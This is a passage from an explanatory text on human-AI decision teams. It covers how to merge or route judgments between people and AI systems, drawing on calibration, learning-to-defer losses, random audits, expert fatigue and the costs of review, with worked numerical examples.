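Both parties are perfectly calibrated. For example, the AI gives a 90% chance of yes on 80 items, and the answer is yes on 72 of them. If each party answers yes whenever it puts the chance above 50%, each is right on 84 items. Following the more confident party means answering yes on all 16 disagreements, where the answer is always no, so this rule gets only 76 items right. Averaging the two probabilities gives 65% on those 16 items, which also means answering yes on all of them and getting 76 right.

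The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. Unless the rule always follows the same party, it will be less accurate than either party on some set of items. Calibration describes how often a party is right at each level of confidence across all items, but combining two judgments well requires knowing how often each party is right when they disagree.

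The theorem allows one exception. If a calibrated party is completely certain, it is always right, so the rule can safely follow it. Confidence of 95% would not be enough for a guarantee. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party decide and having the other overrule it only when it makes an obvious error, as automated systems do with line calls in tennis.

This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how often merging fails in practice. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that make success possible. One is independent errors, which nobody can ensure between a person and an AI. The other is data on how the two parties' answers jointly relate to the truth. In the 100-item example, someone with such data would answer no whenever the two disagreed and yes when both gave 40%, and would get 96 right.

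### Weights that change with the type of item

People can also use records of each item's type to decide when to follow the person and when to follow the AI. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide items into types and give the person and the AI an expected loss on each type. The merged decision gives the person a weight that may vary by type, and its loss on each type lies between the person's and the AI's. In their example, a doctor and an AI grade the severity of a disease in two equally common types of patient, and the loss is the average error in grades.

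| | Doctor | AI | Weight on doctor | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The merged loss of 0.45 is lower than the AI's 0.50. Donahue and colleagues also tried more even losses, 1 and 0.5 for the doctor and 0.35 and 0.65 for the AI, while keeping the same averages and weights. The merged loss was then 0.53, higher than the AI's.

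They prove that complementarity is impossible in this model if one party is at least as good as the other on every type. When the AI has the lower average loss, complementarity occurs if and only if

(H − A) × average weight on the person < covariance of that weight with (a − h)

where H and A are the average losses of the person and the AI, and h and a are their losses on a given type. The left side is the cost of giving weight to a party that is worse on average. The right side measures how closely the weight follows the person's advantage. In the table, the left side is 0.125 and the right side 0.175, and the difference is the improvement of 0.05.

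Combining the two judgments can beat the better one even when the person and the AI find the same type of case harder, as long as the gap in their accuracy varies enough across types and the weights given to their judgments change with it.

Donahue and colleagues also prove that a constant weight never produces complementarity, but they assume that the merged loss can't be lower than both parties' losses on any type. Averaging numbers can break that assumption. If one estimate is $10,000 too high and the other $10,000 too low, their average is exactly right. This is why a constant weight of 23% could produce complementarity in the house-price example. The model therefore fits choices between two answers better than averages of numbers.

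Under the same assumption, a merged system that achieves complementarity can't improve on the person for every type of item. In the table, merging raises the loss for type 2 patients from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46. This matters for fairness if the types correspond to groups such as older and younger patients, because one group can end up worse off even when the average improves.

### Asking a second person

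When records are too sparse to estimate weights, a second person can break the tie between the first person and the AI. Berger and colleagues call this the hybrid confirmation tree.

In the 1,000-item example, the tree accepts 830 shared answers and sends the 170 disagreements to a second person. The AI is right on 110 of those, or 65%, so the tree beats the AI only if the second person is right on more than 65% of them. If the second person is right on 80%, the tree gets 926 items right. At 60%, it gets 892, fewer than the AI's 900. Someone who is 85% accurate overall could easily fall below 65% on the disagreements, because many of them are items the first person got wrong.

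If people are right with probability p, the AI is right with probability m and all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

p² + 2pm − 2p²m

When each person is right 85% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, the tree is right 95.2% of the time, compared with 93.9% for a majority vote of three people. Berger and colleagues found that correlation reduces this advantage. When the AI is more accurate than the people, and people's decisions are highly correlated with each other and with the AI's, the tree still beats the majority vote but not the AI alone.

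*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, reports that individuals working without AI were right 67.8% of the time and that majority votes raised this to 70.5%. If their errors had been independent, voting would have raised accuracy to 75.6%, so shared errors removed about two-thirds of the possible gain.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of rearrest. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. Those gains are relative to a human vote, so they don't by themselves show complementarity. The tree lets an organisation adjust the balance of errors by changing the AI's threshold. A more sensitive AI would send more suspected cancers to the second person, who could reject the false alarms.

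Larger groups can pool their answers too. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues that used a weighted vote to combine people's and AI systems' diagnoses of written medical cases. The study found that groups containing both people and AI were the most accurate. Setting the weights for such a vote requires a substantial set of past cases, which the tree does not need.

### When merging beats perfect routing

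Merging can beat a perfect router because it can produce an answer that neither party gave. In the 100-item example, a perfect router would get 92 right, because both parties lean towards no on eight items where the answer is yes. The rule based on joint records got 96 right.

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case. Each item has one of four labels, and two yes-or-no facts together determine the label. The AI has one fact and the expert has the other, so each can narrow the label to two possibilities and is right half the time. A perfect router, which always picks whichever of them is right, would reach 75%, but a realistic one given only the AI's fact would stay at 50%. A model given both facts is always right.

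This works only if the expert passes on the fact itself or something equally informative. Pugnana and colleagues tested this on about 4,400 chest X-rays. When the merging model received only the expert's healthy-or-not verdict, it did no better than routing. When it received a probability for each of four conditions, accuracy was up to about 5% higher than with routing. Each probability was the share of doctors, out of at least three, who reported that condition, so some of the gain probably came from consulting more doctors. The merged system beat both the simulated expert and the AI only when it used expert input on at least 95% of the images.

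Merging has another advantage when the person knows facts that the AI lacks. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a router has to choose between the person and the AI without those facts. If a patient has told the doctor something decisive, the router can't use it to assign the case to the doctor. A merging rule receives the doctor's answer, which already reflects what the patient said.

The drawback is that a person has to judge every item. At three minutes each, the first person in the 1,000-item example would need 50 hours, and in the hybrid confirmation tree the second would need another 8.5. If the second person is right on 80% of the disagreements, the tree avoids 26 of the AI's 100 errors, or about one per 2.25 hours of work. The realistic router described earlier avoided 20 errors in ten hours. Avoiding six more with the tree would take another 48.5 hours, which might be worthwhile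 for cancer diagnoses but probably not for spam.

Some of that work can't affect the result. In the example of the doctor and the AI, the doctor's answer changes the decision only when the AI puts the chance of disease between about 11% and 82%. Leaving the other patients to the AI would save the doctor's time without changing any decisions.

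## How to decide which items go to a person

The simplest router uses the AI's own confidence. An organisation sets a confidence threshold, lets the AI decide every item at or above it, and sends the rest to a person. Most AI systems produce a confidence figure with each answer or on request, so this router needs almost no extra data and can assign an item before anyone has looked at it.

### Calibration and the confidence threshold

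A 90% confidence threshold is reliable only if the AI is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. To check this, researchers take past items with known answers, group them by the AI's confidence, and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. If answers given with 90% confidence were right only 75% of the time, researchers can fit a curve that converts 90% to about 75% and adjusts other confidence levels in the same way. Xu and colleagues did this for GPT-5-mini in their study of question answering and deception, reducing the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 18 percentage points to 8.

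This correction changes the confidence figures but keeps the items in the same order, apart from some ties, so a router that sends the person the 200 items with the lowest confidence will send much the same 200 before and after. The correction is still useful because the router can compare the corrected figures with the person's chance of being right.

An AI that is right on 90% of items and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but the router can't use that confidence to decide which items go to a person. For this reason, Nalisnick and colleagues treat calibration as a matter of degree. In its weakest form, the AI's confidence matches its average accuracy only across the whole set of items. Stronger forms require a match within smaller and smaller groups.

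Researchers often use a statistic called AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

Suppose the AI in the 1,000-item example is calibrated and its confidence takes one of four values. The AI still makes 100 errors in total, and the person makes 150.

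| AI's confidence | Items | AI wrong | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 5 | 26 |
| 95% | 200 | 10 | 22 |
| 85% | 100 | 15 | 20 |
| 65% | 200 | 70 | 82 |

Raising the threshold leaves the AI with fewer items and a lower error rate on the ones it keeps.

| Items the AI decides | AI's error rate on them | AI's errors | Person's errors on the rest | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
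| 800 | 3.8% | 30 | 82 | 112 |
| 700 | 2.1% | 15 | 102 | 117 |
| 500 | 1% | 5 | 124 | 129 |

In this example, the person is less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so sending items to the person raises total errors from 100 to 129. An organisation that tracked only its automated decisions would miss this increase, because the error rate for those decisions would fall from 10% to 1%.

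Since at least 1970, theorists have studied systems that can decline to answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) explains that the traditional approach gives every declined item the same penalty, c, and lets the system answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. If c is the person's average error rate of 15%, the threshold is 85%, and the 200 items on which the system is 65% confident go to the person. The person is right on only 59% of those items, despite being right on 85% of items overall.

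### Why low confidence is not enough

Sending an item to a person raises expected accuracy only if the person is more likely than the AI to get it right. Items that an AI has low confidence on are often blurred, ambiguous or unusual, and many of them are hard for people too.

A group of items that is hard for both the AI and the person may still contain some worth sending to the person. Suppose the 200 items at 65% confidence split evenly into two types. The AI is right on 65 of the 100 items of each type, while the person is right on 80 of the first type and 38 of the second. Sending the person only the first type would cut total errors from 100 to 85. A confidence threshold can't separate the two types, because the AI's confidence is the same on both.

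Xu and colleagues examined the items on which GPT-5-mini had the lowest confidence, mostly the bottom tenth from each source. On the 122 such items in their test set, the AI was right on 37.7% and a majority vote of people was right on 35.2%. A perfect router, which always chooses the correct answer if either the AI or the majority vote has it, would have reached 53.3%. People could therefore have corrected some of the AI's errors, but low confidence mainly identified questions that were hard for both.

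Xu and colleagues tuned several routers' thresholds on 634 items, then tested the routers on the full test set of 952 other items. The best results raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, while a plain threshold on the AI's confidence reached 69.2%. The two rules that reached 69.3% also used the person's confidence, so a person would have to judge an item before the rule could assign it, which removes much of the saving in human time. Their improvement amounts to four items, three factual searches and one science question, based on the published accuracies for each source. The researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the result is compatible with no improvement.

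This is partly because people could correct the AI on only 8.9% of items, so there was little to gain. The tuned routers left 93% to 99% of items with the AI. Another reason is that the AI's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.81 on a mixed set of items but about 0.50 on the deception tasks, where it could have helped most. Those tasks included the SHADE-Arena transcripts, on which people and the AI erred on the same items less often than chance would predict. Recalibration can't fix an AUROC of 0.50, because confidence at that level doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

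Xu and colleagues also tested assistance on the low-confidence items. When people saw the AI's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, their individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, marginally above the AI's 37.7%. The accuracy of majority votes rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%. Individual accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on items it got wrong, and the smaller rise could easily be due to chance. People seem to have gained mainly by adopting the AI's correct answers, which the organisation would have had without involving people.

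In another form of assistance, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and asked people for help with those it was least sure of. This raised accuracy on factual searches. On the deception transcripts, it produced no right answers, because the AI wrote smaller questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never asked whether the assistant in the transcript was behaving suspiciously. Neither form of assistance raised accuracy on the full test set above 69.3%.

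### Predicting both parties' errors

Raghu and colleagues built a router that takes account of the person as well as the AI. For each photograph of the back of the eye, one network estimated the chance that a doctor would misjudge it, and another estimated the chance that the diagnostic algorithm would. The router then ranked the photographs by the difference:

score = doctor's chance of error − algorithm's chance of error

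The algorithm took the photographs with the highest scores and doctors took the rest. Suppose the doctor has an estimated 12% chance of error and the algorithm 3% on one photograph, and the estimates are 30% and 28% on another. The algorithm is far less reliable on the second photograph, but both photographs have positive scores because the doctor is more likely to be wrong, so sending either to a single doctor would be expected to add errors. A photograph with estimates of 4% for the doctor and 10% for the algorithm has a negative score and should go to the doctor.

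Doctors had the lower chance of error on only about 5% of the photographs. A simpler router that ranked photographs only by the algorithm's uncertainty beat both the algorithm alone and the doctors alone, but ranking by the difference between the algorithm's and the doctors' chances of error did better. The algorithm made no errors on the 44% of photographs that ranked safest by this difference, compared with the 35% that ranked safest by its own uncertainty. An organisation that considers an AI's error much worse than a doctor's could still automate that 44%.

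Raghu and colleagues got much better results when they ranked the photographs by actual error rates, which nobody would know in advance, than when they used predicted error rates. They conclude that improving the router might help more than slightly improving the algorithm's diagnoses.

Some of the shortfall may come from how the two networks learned. The network that predicted doctors' errors learned from whether doctors disagreed with each other, so a photograph that misled all of them would have looked easy. The network that predicted the algorithm's errors learned from whether the algorithm agreed with the doctors, so a correct diagnosis could count as a mistake. But the researchers tested the final division of work against a better standard, a grade that several doctors agreed on after discussing the photograph. CoDoC, a later system tested on breast screening, also learns from past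 cases when to rely on the clinician.

### Learning to defer

Raghu and colleagues trained the diagnostic algorithm first and the router afterwards. Other researchers train the two together, an approach they call learning to defer. Each training example consists of an input x, such as an X-ray, the right answer y, and the person's answer m. Let h(x) be the AI's answer, and let r(x) be 1 if the router sends the item to the person and 0 if the AI decides it. The team's loss is

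L = average of [(1 − r(x)) × 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) × 1{m ≠ y}]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. Only the error of whichever party decides the item counts, so L is simply the share of items that the team gets wrong.

Mozannar and Sontag set out the ideal rule for minimising this loss. The AI should always choose the most probable label, and the router should send the item to the person when

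P(person is right | x) ≥ highest P(label | x)

Suppose that, given an X-ray, three diagnoses have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The item should go to a doctor who has a 60% chance of being right on X-rays like it, but not to one who has a 45% chance. If the most probable diagnosis has a probability of 95%, the item should still go to a doctor who would be right 97% of the time. Under this rule, low confidence is neither sufficient nor necessary for sending an item to a person. (The rule treats human time as free. If consulting a person has a cost, the person's advantage must be at least as large as that cost.)

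The person's chance of being right is an average over all the items that the router can't distinguish. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of a large group of similar X-rays. A doctor is right on 90% of them when the patient has mentioned a telling symptom, which happens half the time, and on 60% when the patient has not. The router has no data on what the patient said, so it uses the doctor's average accuracy of 75% and gives every X-ray to the AI. With that data, it would send the doctor the half where the patient mentioned the symptom, raising overall accuracy from 80% to 85%.

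Better training can't remove this kind of loss, because the router can't be calibrated finely enough here to locate where each party is better. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that such calibration is necessary. They also point out that if a router needed a complete description of how both parties behave, it could make the predictions itself and the team would be unnecessary. Learning to defer requires less, because the router has to predict only whether the person will be right, not what the person will answer.

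### A loss that a network can learn from

A neural network learns through many tiny adjustments to its internal settings, each in a direction that reduces the loss. The team's loss counts errors, so a tiny adjustment usually changes no decision and leaves the loss unchanged, and when one does change a decision, the loss jumps. The loss therefore provides no direction for adjustments, and finding its minimum by other methods is computationally hard. Researchers instead train the network on a smooth substitute loss, which they try to design so that minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the team's loss.

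The substitute that Mozannar and Sontag designed treats "send to the person" as one more label. The network produces a score for each real label and one for sending, and a standard function called softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If q(y) is the share of the right label and q(send) is the share for sending, the loss on one item is

substitute loss = −log q(y) − 1{m = y} × log q(send)

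The first part shrinks as the right label's share grows. The second part applies only if the person was right, and it shrinks as the share for sending the item to the person grows. If the person was wrong, only the first part applies, so training reduces the share for sending.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, each share settles at the corresponding probability divided by 1 plus the person's chance of being right. For the X-ray with diagnoses at 50%, 30% and 20% and a doctor with a 60% chance, the divisor is 1.6:

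| Option | Probability | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis A | 50% | 31% |
| Diagnosis B | 30% | 19% |
| Diagnosis C | 20% | 12.5% |
| Send to the doctor | 60% | 37.5% |

All four numbers have the same divisor, so the largest probability also has the largest share. Choosing the option with the largest share therefore gives the same decision as the ideal rule. Researchers call a substitute with this property "consistent".

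Joint training can also help when the AI is too simple, or has too little data, to do well on every item. An AI that will hand one kind of item to a person doesn't need to learn that kind. Mozannar and Sontag ran 200 simulations with two groups of items, an expert who was as good as possible on one group, and an AI that could draw only a straight boundary between labels. Joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than training the AI and a predictor of the expert's errors separately. It did better than separate training only when the researchers stopped the AI from learning the labels of items that the expert got right.

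Another test of the method used small photographs in ten categories and a simulated annotator that drew its answers from those of real people and was 95.2% accurate. With joint training, the team was 96.3% accurate and the AI decided 52% of the photographs. With separate training, the team was 95.1% accurate, no better than the annotator alone, but the AI decided 79% of the photographs. An organisation with few staff might reasonably prefer separate training, despite its lower accuracy, because it leaves less work for people.

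A router can also change how errors fall on different groups. In a test on 24,783 tweets, an AI wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African American English more often than other harmless tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two rates. The gap for a simulated moderator was only 0.03. When a router chose whichever of the two it estimated to be more reliable, the team's gap was 0.449, about twice the AI's. With a different simulated moderator, who was less accurate on the other tweets, the team's gap was 0.151. An organisation has to test the whole team, because it can't work out the team's effect on different groups by averaging the effects of its members.

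### When a learned router does worse than the AI alone

The consistency proof assumes unlimited data, and later researchers have found several ways in which training goes wrong without it. One is that the network can give an impossible figure for the person's chance of being right, which an organisation may want to know for its own sake. In theory, this chance equals q(send)/(1 − q(send)), where q(send) is the share the network gives to sending the item to the person. If that share is 0.6, the formula gives 150%. Verma and colleagues replaced the shares with a separate yes-or-no estimate for each label and each expert, which keeps every figure between 0 and 100%. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and other repairs.

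Adding a penalty for consulting a person to the loss causes another problem. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *When More Experts Hurt* that the penalty makes the network spread some probability across wrong labels, which weakens the AI's own predictions. Researchers have dealt with this by correcting the router after training or by removing the unwanted term from the loss.

Liu and colleagues show that a similar weakness arises without any charge when the router can choose among several experts. Each expert who is right adds a term to the loss, so the divisor becomes 1 plus the sum of the experts' chances of being right. With ten doctors who each have a 60% chance of being right on the X-ray, the divisor is 7, and the shares for the three diagnoses fall to 7.1%, 4.3% and 2.9%. The two most likely diagnoses are now less than 3 percentage points apart, down from 12.5 with one doctor,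 so a network with limited data can more easily confuse them. In theory, extra experts can't do harm, because an ideal router can leave them unused.

The effect was large in experiments on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with simulated experts on dog breeds. As the number of experts increased from 4 to 20, the error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with the extended version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, and from 45.8% to 66.6% with separate yes-or-no estimates. Adding experts also raised the error rate on datasets with answers from real experts. On one of these, Chaoyang, it rose from 1.3% with two experts to 3.4% with eight.

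Liu and colleagues propose a fix called PiCCE. Among the experts who were right on a training item, it keeps only the one the network currently scores highest. The divisor then can't exceed 2, however many experts there are. With 20 dog experts, PiCCE reduced the error rate from 48.0% to 41.3%. On Chaoyang with eight experts, the error rate fell from 3.4% to 2.0%, still higher than with two experts.

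Montreuil and colleagues found that PiCCE lowers the scores of the experts it leaves out even though they were right, so an early lead for one expert tends to grow. In a simulation with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on the items that several experts got right, while the method Montreuil and colleagues propose chose the specialist on 99.4% of them.

They also trained several methods on small photographs with simulated experts whose skills largely overlapped. The table shows the accuracy of the whole team.

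| Method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, trained without experts | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Asymmetric softmax (Cao and colleagues) | 86.0% | 82.7% | 78.3% |
| Acceptable-set loss (Mao and colleagues) | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Separate estimates (Montreuil and colleagues) | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |

Three of the four methods that could consult experts were less accurate than an AI working alone. Only the method of Montreuil and colleagues was more accurate, by about one percentage point. It assigns the labels probabilities that add up to 1 and separately estimates each expert's probability of being right. The router then compares the most likely label with the expert most likely to be right. Adding an expert no longer changes the training signal for the labels or for the other experts.

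This is close to what Raghu and colleagues did in 2019, when they estimated each party's errors separately and compared them. It also gives up much of the specialisation that motivated joint training, because training no longer adjusts the AI's label scores to what the experts do well. That is probably worthwhile for a large AI with plenty of data, but not for a small AI with little. The evidence for the new method comes from its own designers, who tested it on modest datasets. But an organisation can easily guard against the failure by comparing any learned router with the same AI trained alone.

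### Learning from the items that people happen to see

All these methods need data on how the person performs across a wide range of items, and collecting human answers is expensive. Mozannar and Sontag considered a case with human answers for 5,000 photographs and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when the person would be wrong, used its predictions to fill in the missing information for the 50,000, and then trained the router on all 55,000. This was the version that reached 96.3%. Training the router first on the 50,000 and then adjusting it on the 5,000 reached 96.0%.

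Filling in the gaps worked partly because the 5,000 photographs were a random sample. Once a router is in use, the person sees only the items it sends them. In the 1,000-item example with a threshold of 85%, the person judges the 200 hardest items and gets 59% right. The person would get 91.5% of the other 800 right, but never judges them, so the data doesn't show this. If the router were retrained as though the 59% figure applied to every item, it would send the person even fewer items, leaving even less evidence for correcting the mistake. The AI's errors on the 800 may also go unnoticed, because nobody else looks at those items.

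Random audits are the most direct remedy. The organisation picks some of the items that the AI would normally decide and has the person judge those as well. Suppose that it audits 5% of the 800, or 40 items, and the person gets 37 right. Each audited item represents 20 automated ones, so the estimate for all 1,000 items is

118 + (37 × 20) = 858 right

where 118 is the number that the person got right among the 200 that the router sent. The true figure is 850. The AI's answer can still stand as the decision on audited items, so the audit doesn't have to affect accuracy. Someone does have to establish the right answers independently, though. If the organisation treats the person's answer as the truth, the person will appear to make no mistakes.

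Measuring a low error rate precisely through audits takes a long time. The AI makes 30 errors on the 800 automated items, and auditing 40 of those items would catch only one or two errors on average. Estimating the AI's error rate of 3.75% to within about 0.8 percentage points would take around 2,000 audited items, or 100 hours at three minutes each.

Online learning builds this kind of exploration into the router, which keeps adjusting as items arrive. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for settings where the available experts change over time. For each item, the router either chooses a label itself or picks one of the available experts. The only feedback it gets is whether that choice was right. The feedback doesn't include the right label if the router's own was wrong, or how the other experts would have done. The router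 usually takes the highest-scoring option, but it picks one at random for a small share of items. The less likely an option was to be picked, the more weight its result receives, as with the audited items.

Dang and colleagues prove a limit on how many more errors the router makes than the best fixed rule of the same simple type. Under certain technical assumptions, the expected excess grows no faster than the number of items to the power of two-thirds. The limit on the average excess per item therefore falls to a tenth of its value when the number of items grows a thousandfold. This limit is higher when there are more labels or experts.

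The random choices are a practical difficulty because they include labels as well as people. With ten labels, two experts and random choices on 6% of items, about 5% of all items would receive a random label. That may be tolerable for sorting holiday photographs, but not for diagnosing patients. An organisation can avoid random labels where the right answer eventually becomes known anyway, because it then lacks only the person's answers on automated items, which it can get through random audits.

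### When a person's accuracy changes

Past records can also lead to poor routing, because people's accuracy changes as they get tired, gain experience or lose concentration. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The ideal rule still applies, but the person's chance of being right depends on the time as well as the item. Suppose an AI has an 85% chance of being right on an X-ray, and a doctor's accuracy on such cases is 90% at nine o'clock and 80% at noon. The X-ray should go to the doctor at nine but not at noon.

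Mou and colleagues tested two ways of tracking such changes. One learns a separate score for sending an item to the person at each point in a work session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one item to the next, including whether the person was right on the last item they received. They trained both on sequences of 50 photographs with simulated annotators whose accuracy rose and fell as it did for three real annotators. The table compares the recurrent version with an ordinary router that ignores time.

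| Annotator | Ordinary router | Recurrent router | Recurrent router without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Most of the gain remained when the router received no feedback on the annotator's recent answers, so the gain came mainly from learning the usual pattern of a session. Feedback mattered more when the annotator departed from that pattern. When one annotator's accuracy suddenly dropped by 15 percentage points, feedback raised the team's accuracy by 0.58 points.

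Simulated annotators' errors don't depend on how hard a photograph is, so Mou and colleagues also replayed the real annotators' answers. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, but with only 200 answers from each annotator, the smallest could be due to chance. In a test on chest X-rays, the recurrent router raised the team's average AUROC, a measure of how well it separated X-rays with a given finding from those without, from 0.792 to 0.836. The simulated radiologist tired in a pattern taken from a real study, but the researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make the differences between methods easier to see, so the size of that gain is a poor guide to what a hospital could expect.

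Tracking a person also brings back the problem of missing answers. A router that has stopped sending items to a tired person gets no evidence that the person has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still sending an occasional item, which would work like a random audit. They also warn that an hour-by-hour record of someone's mistakes could be used to monitor staff, and recommend using it only for routing. Their model doesn't account for how routing affects the person, who may work differently after learning that the AI keeps the easy items.

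## What review costs, limited staff and unequal stakes change

A router that only minimises the number of errors doesn't account for the cost of human review, the limited number of reviewers, or how much more harmful some errors are than others.

To take account of this, an organisation can compare the expected cost of each choice. Let C be the cost of an error, c the cost of a review, and v the scarcity value of the reviewer's time, meaning what that time would be worth on the next-best item. If the AI decides, the expected cost is C times the AI's chance of error. If the person decides, it is C times the person's chance of error, plus c and v. The item should therefore go to the person when

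C × (AI's chance of error − person's chance of error) > c + v

Suppose an error costs $100, and the AI has a 30% chance of making one and the person has an 18% chance. A review costs $5, and the reviewer's time has a scarcity value of $4. Giving the item to the person reduces the expected cost of errors by $12, which is more than the combined $9 for the review and the reviewer's time, so the person should decide. If the person's chance of error were 22%, the reduction would be only $8, and the AI should decide even though the person is more accurate.

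*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) derives a similar rule from a model of a review queue but leaves out reviewers' errors, so it would put the gain in this example at $30. Ignoring those errors is a reasonable shortcut if reviewers are almost always right, but otherwise it sends them too many items.

### The price of an avoided error

In the 1,000-item example, the realistic router sent the person 200 items and reduced errors from 100 to 80. At $40 an hour, a three-minute review costs $2, so the 200 reviews cost $400, or $20 for each error avoided. Routing is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $20. If each review also has a scarcity value of $1, this threshold rises to $30.

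An average like this can hide reviews that aren't worth doing. Suppose the 100 most promising items account for 15 of the 20 avoided errors. Those 15 cost about $13 each to avoid, and the other five cost $40 each. If an error costs $25 and reviewers have time to spare, reviewing all 200 items saves $100 overall, but reviewing only the most promising 100 saves $175.

More thorough arrangements can be very expensive for each additional error they avoid. In the earlier comparison, the hybrid confirmation tree avoided six more errors than this router but needed 970 more reviews. At $2 each, those reviews cost $1,940, or about $320 per additional error avoided. Each field needs its own figures, because a review may take seconds for a post, minutes for an X-ray and much longer for a code change.

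### Absolute and comparative advantage

A person has an absolute advantage on a type of item if they are more accurate on it than the AI. When reviewers have time to spare, v is zero, so an organisation can consider each item separately. It should give the person an item if their absolute advantage on it is worth more than the review costs.

When reviewers are short of time, taking one item means giving up another. The organisation then has to consider comparative advantage by comparing how much better the person is than the AI on each type of item, relative to the time it takes. In this invented example, a person and an AI read two types of scan.

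| | Routine scans | Complex scans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of error | 10% | 30% |
| Person's chance of error | 4% | 18% |
| Minutes per review | 1 | 4 |
| Errors avoided per hour of review | 3.6 | 1.8 |

The person is more accurate than the AI on both types of scan, especially complex ones. But an hour spent on routine scans avoids twice as many errors as an hour spent on complex ones, so if there are enough routine scans to fill the person's day, the AI should read all the complex scans. If each error costs $100, having the person spend four minutes on a complex scan saves an average of $12, while spending that time on routine scans saves $24.

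Scarcity value also helps an organisation decide whether to hire. If the current staff can read all the routine scans but none of the complex ones, another hour of review would be worth $180, so hiring someone at $40 an hour would easily be worthwhile.

Economists use comparative advantage to explain how work moves between people and machines. *Tasks at Work* (2026) describes automation as equipment, robots, software or algorithms taking over tasks that workers used to do. Comparative advantage comes from trade theory, in which a country that is worse at producing everything still has something to export because the other country can't produce everything at once. Likewise, a person who is less accurate than an AI on every type of item should still get some of the work, but only if the AI's capacity is also limited.

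In one version of the 1,000-item example, the person was less accurate than the AI at every level of the AI's confidence. Suppose computing is so expensive that the AI can handle only 500 items. The person should then take the 500 easiest items, where the AI's lead is smallest, for a total of 121 errors. Giving the person the 500 items on which the AI is least confident would lead to 129 errors.

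Even with limited capacity, comparative advantage can be misleading if the items are steps in a longer process. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can fail when an AI carries out several adjacent steps as a chain. For example, suppose an AI handles the first and third steps of an insurance claim, and having a person do the second would save $3 in errors. If passing the claim between them costs $2 each way, the AI should do all three steps.

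### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

So far, all errors have counted equally, but in breast screening a missed cancer usually does much more harm than an unnecessary recall. A router that ignores such differences can improve accuracy and still raise costs. In the 1,000-item example, the router removed 45 errors and added 25. If the 45 were false alarms at $10 each and the 25 were misses at $100 each, routing would save $450 but cost $2,500.

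Unequal costs also change which items a person should see. Suppose missing a disease costs $900 and a false alarm costs $100. If a calibrated AI gives a patient a probability p of having the disease, clearing the patient costs $900 × p on average, and recalling them costs $100 × (1 − p). The AI should therefore recall anyone with a probability above 10%.

The doctor in the earlier Bayes' rule example missed 20% of patients with the disease and gave false alarms for 10% of those without it. If those rates don't depend on the probability the AI gives, the expected costs are as follows.

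| AI's probability of disease | AI's cheaper choice | Cost if AI decides | Cost if doctor decides | Saving from the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Clear | $9 | $12 | −$3 |
| 10% | Either | $90 | $27 | $63 |
| 30% | Recall | $70 | $61 | $9 |
| 50% | Recall | $50 | $95 | −$45 |

Sending the doctor the patient at 50%, about whom the AI is least certain, would raise the expected cost because the doctor might clear someone who should be recalled. If review were free, the doctor should decide when the AI's probability is between about 1.4% and 33%. Adding a total of $9 for the review and the doctor's scarce time narrows that range to between 2.6% and 30%. If review were free and misses and false alarms cost the same, the range would be 11% to 82%, so a router built to reduce the number of errors would send the doctor many of the wrong patients.

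### When reviews pile up

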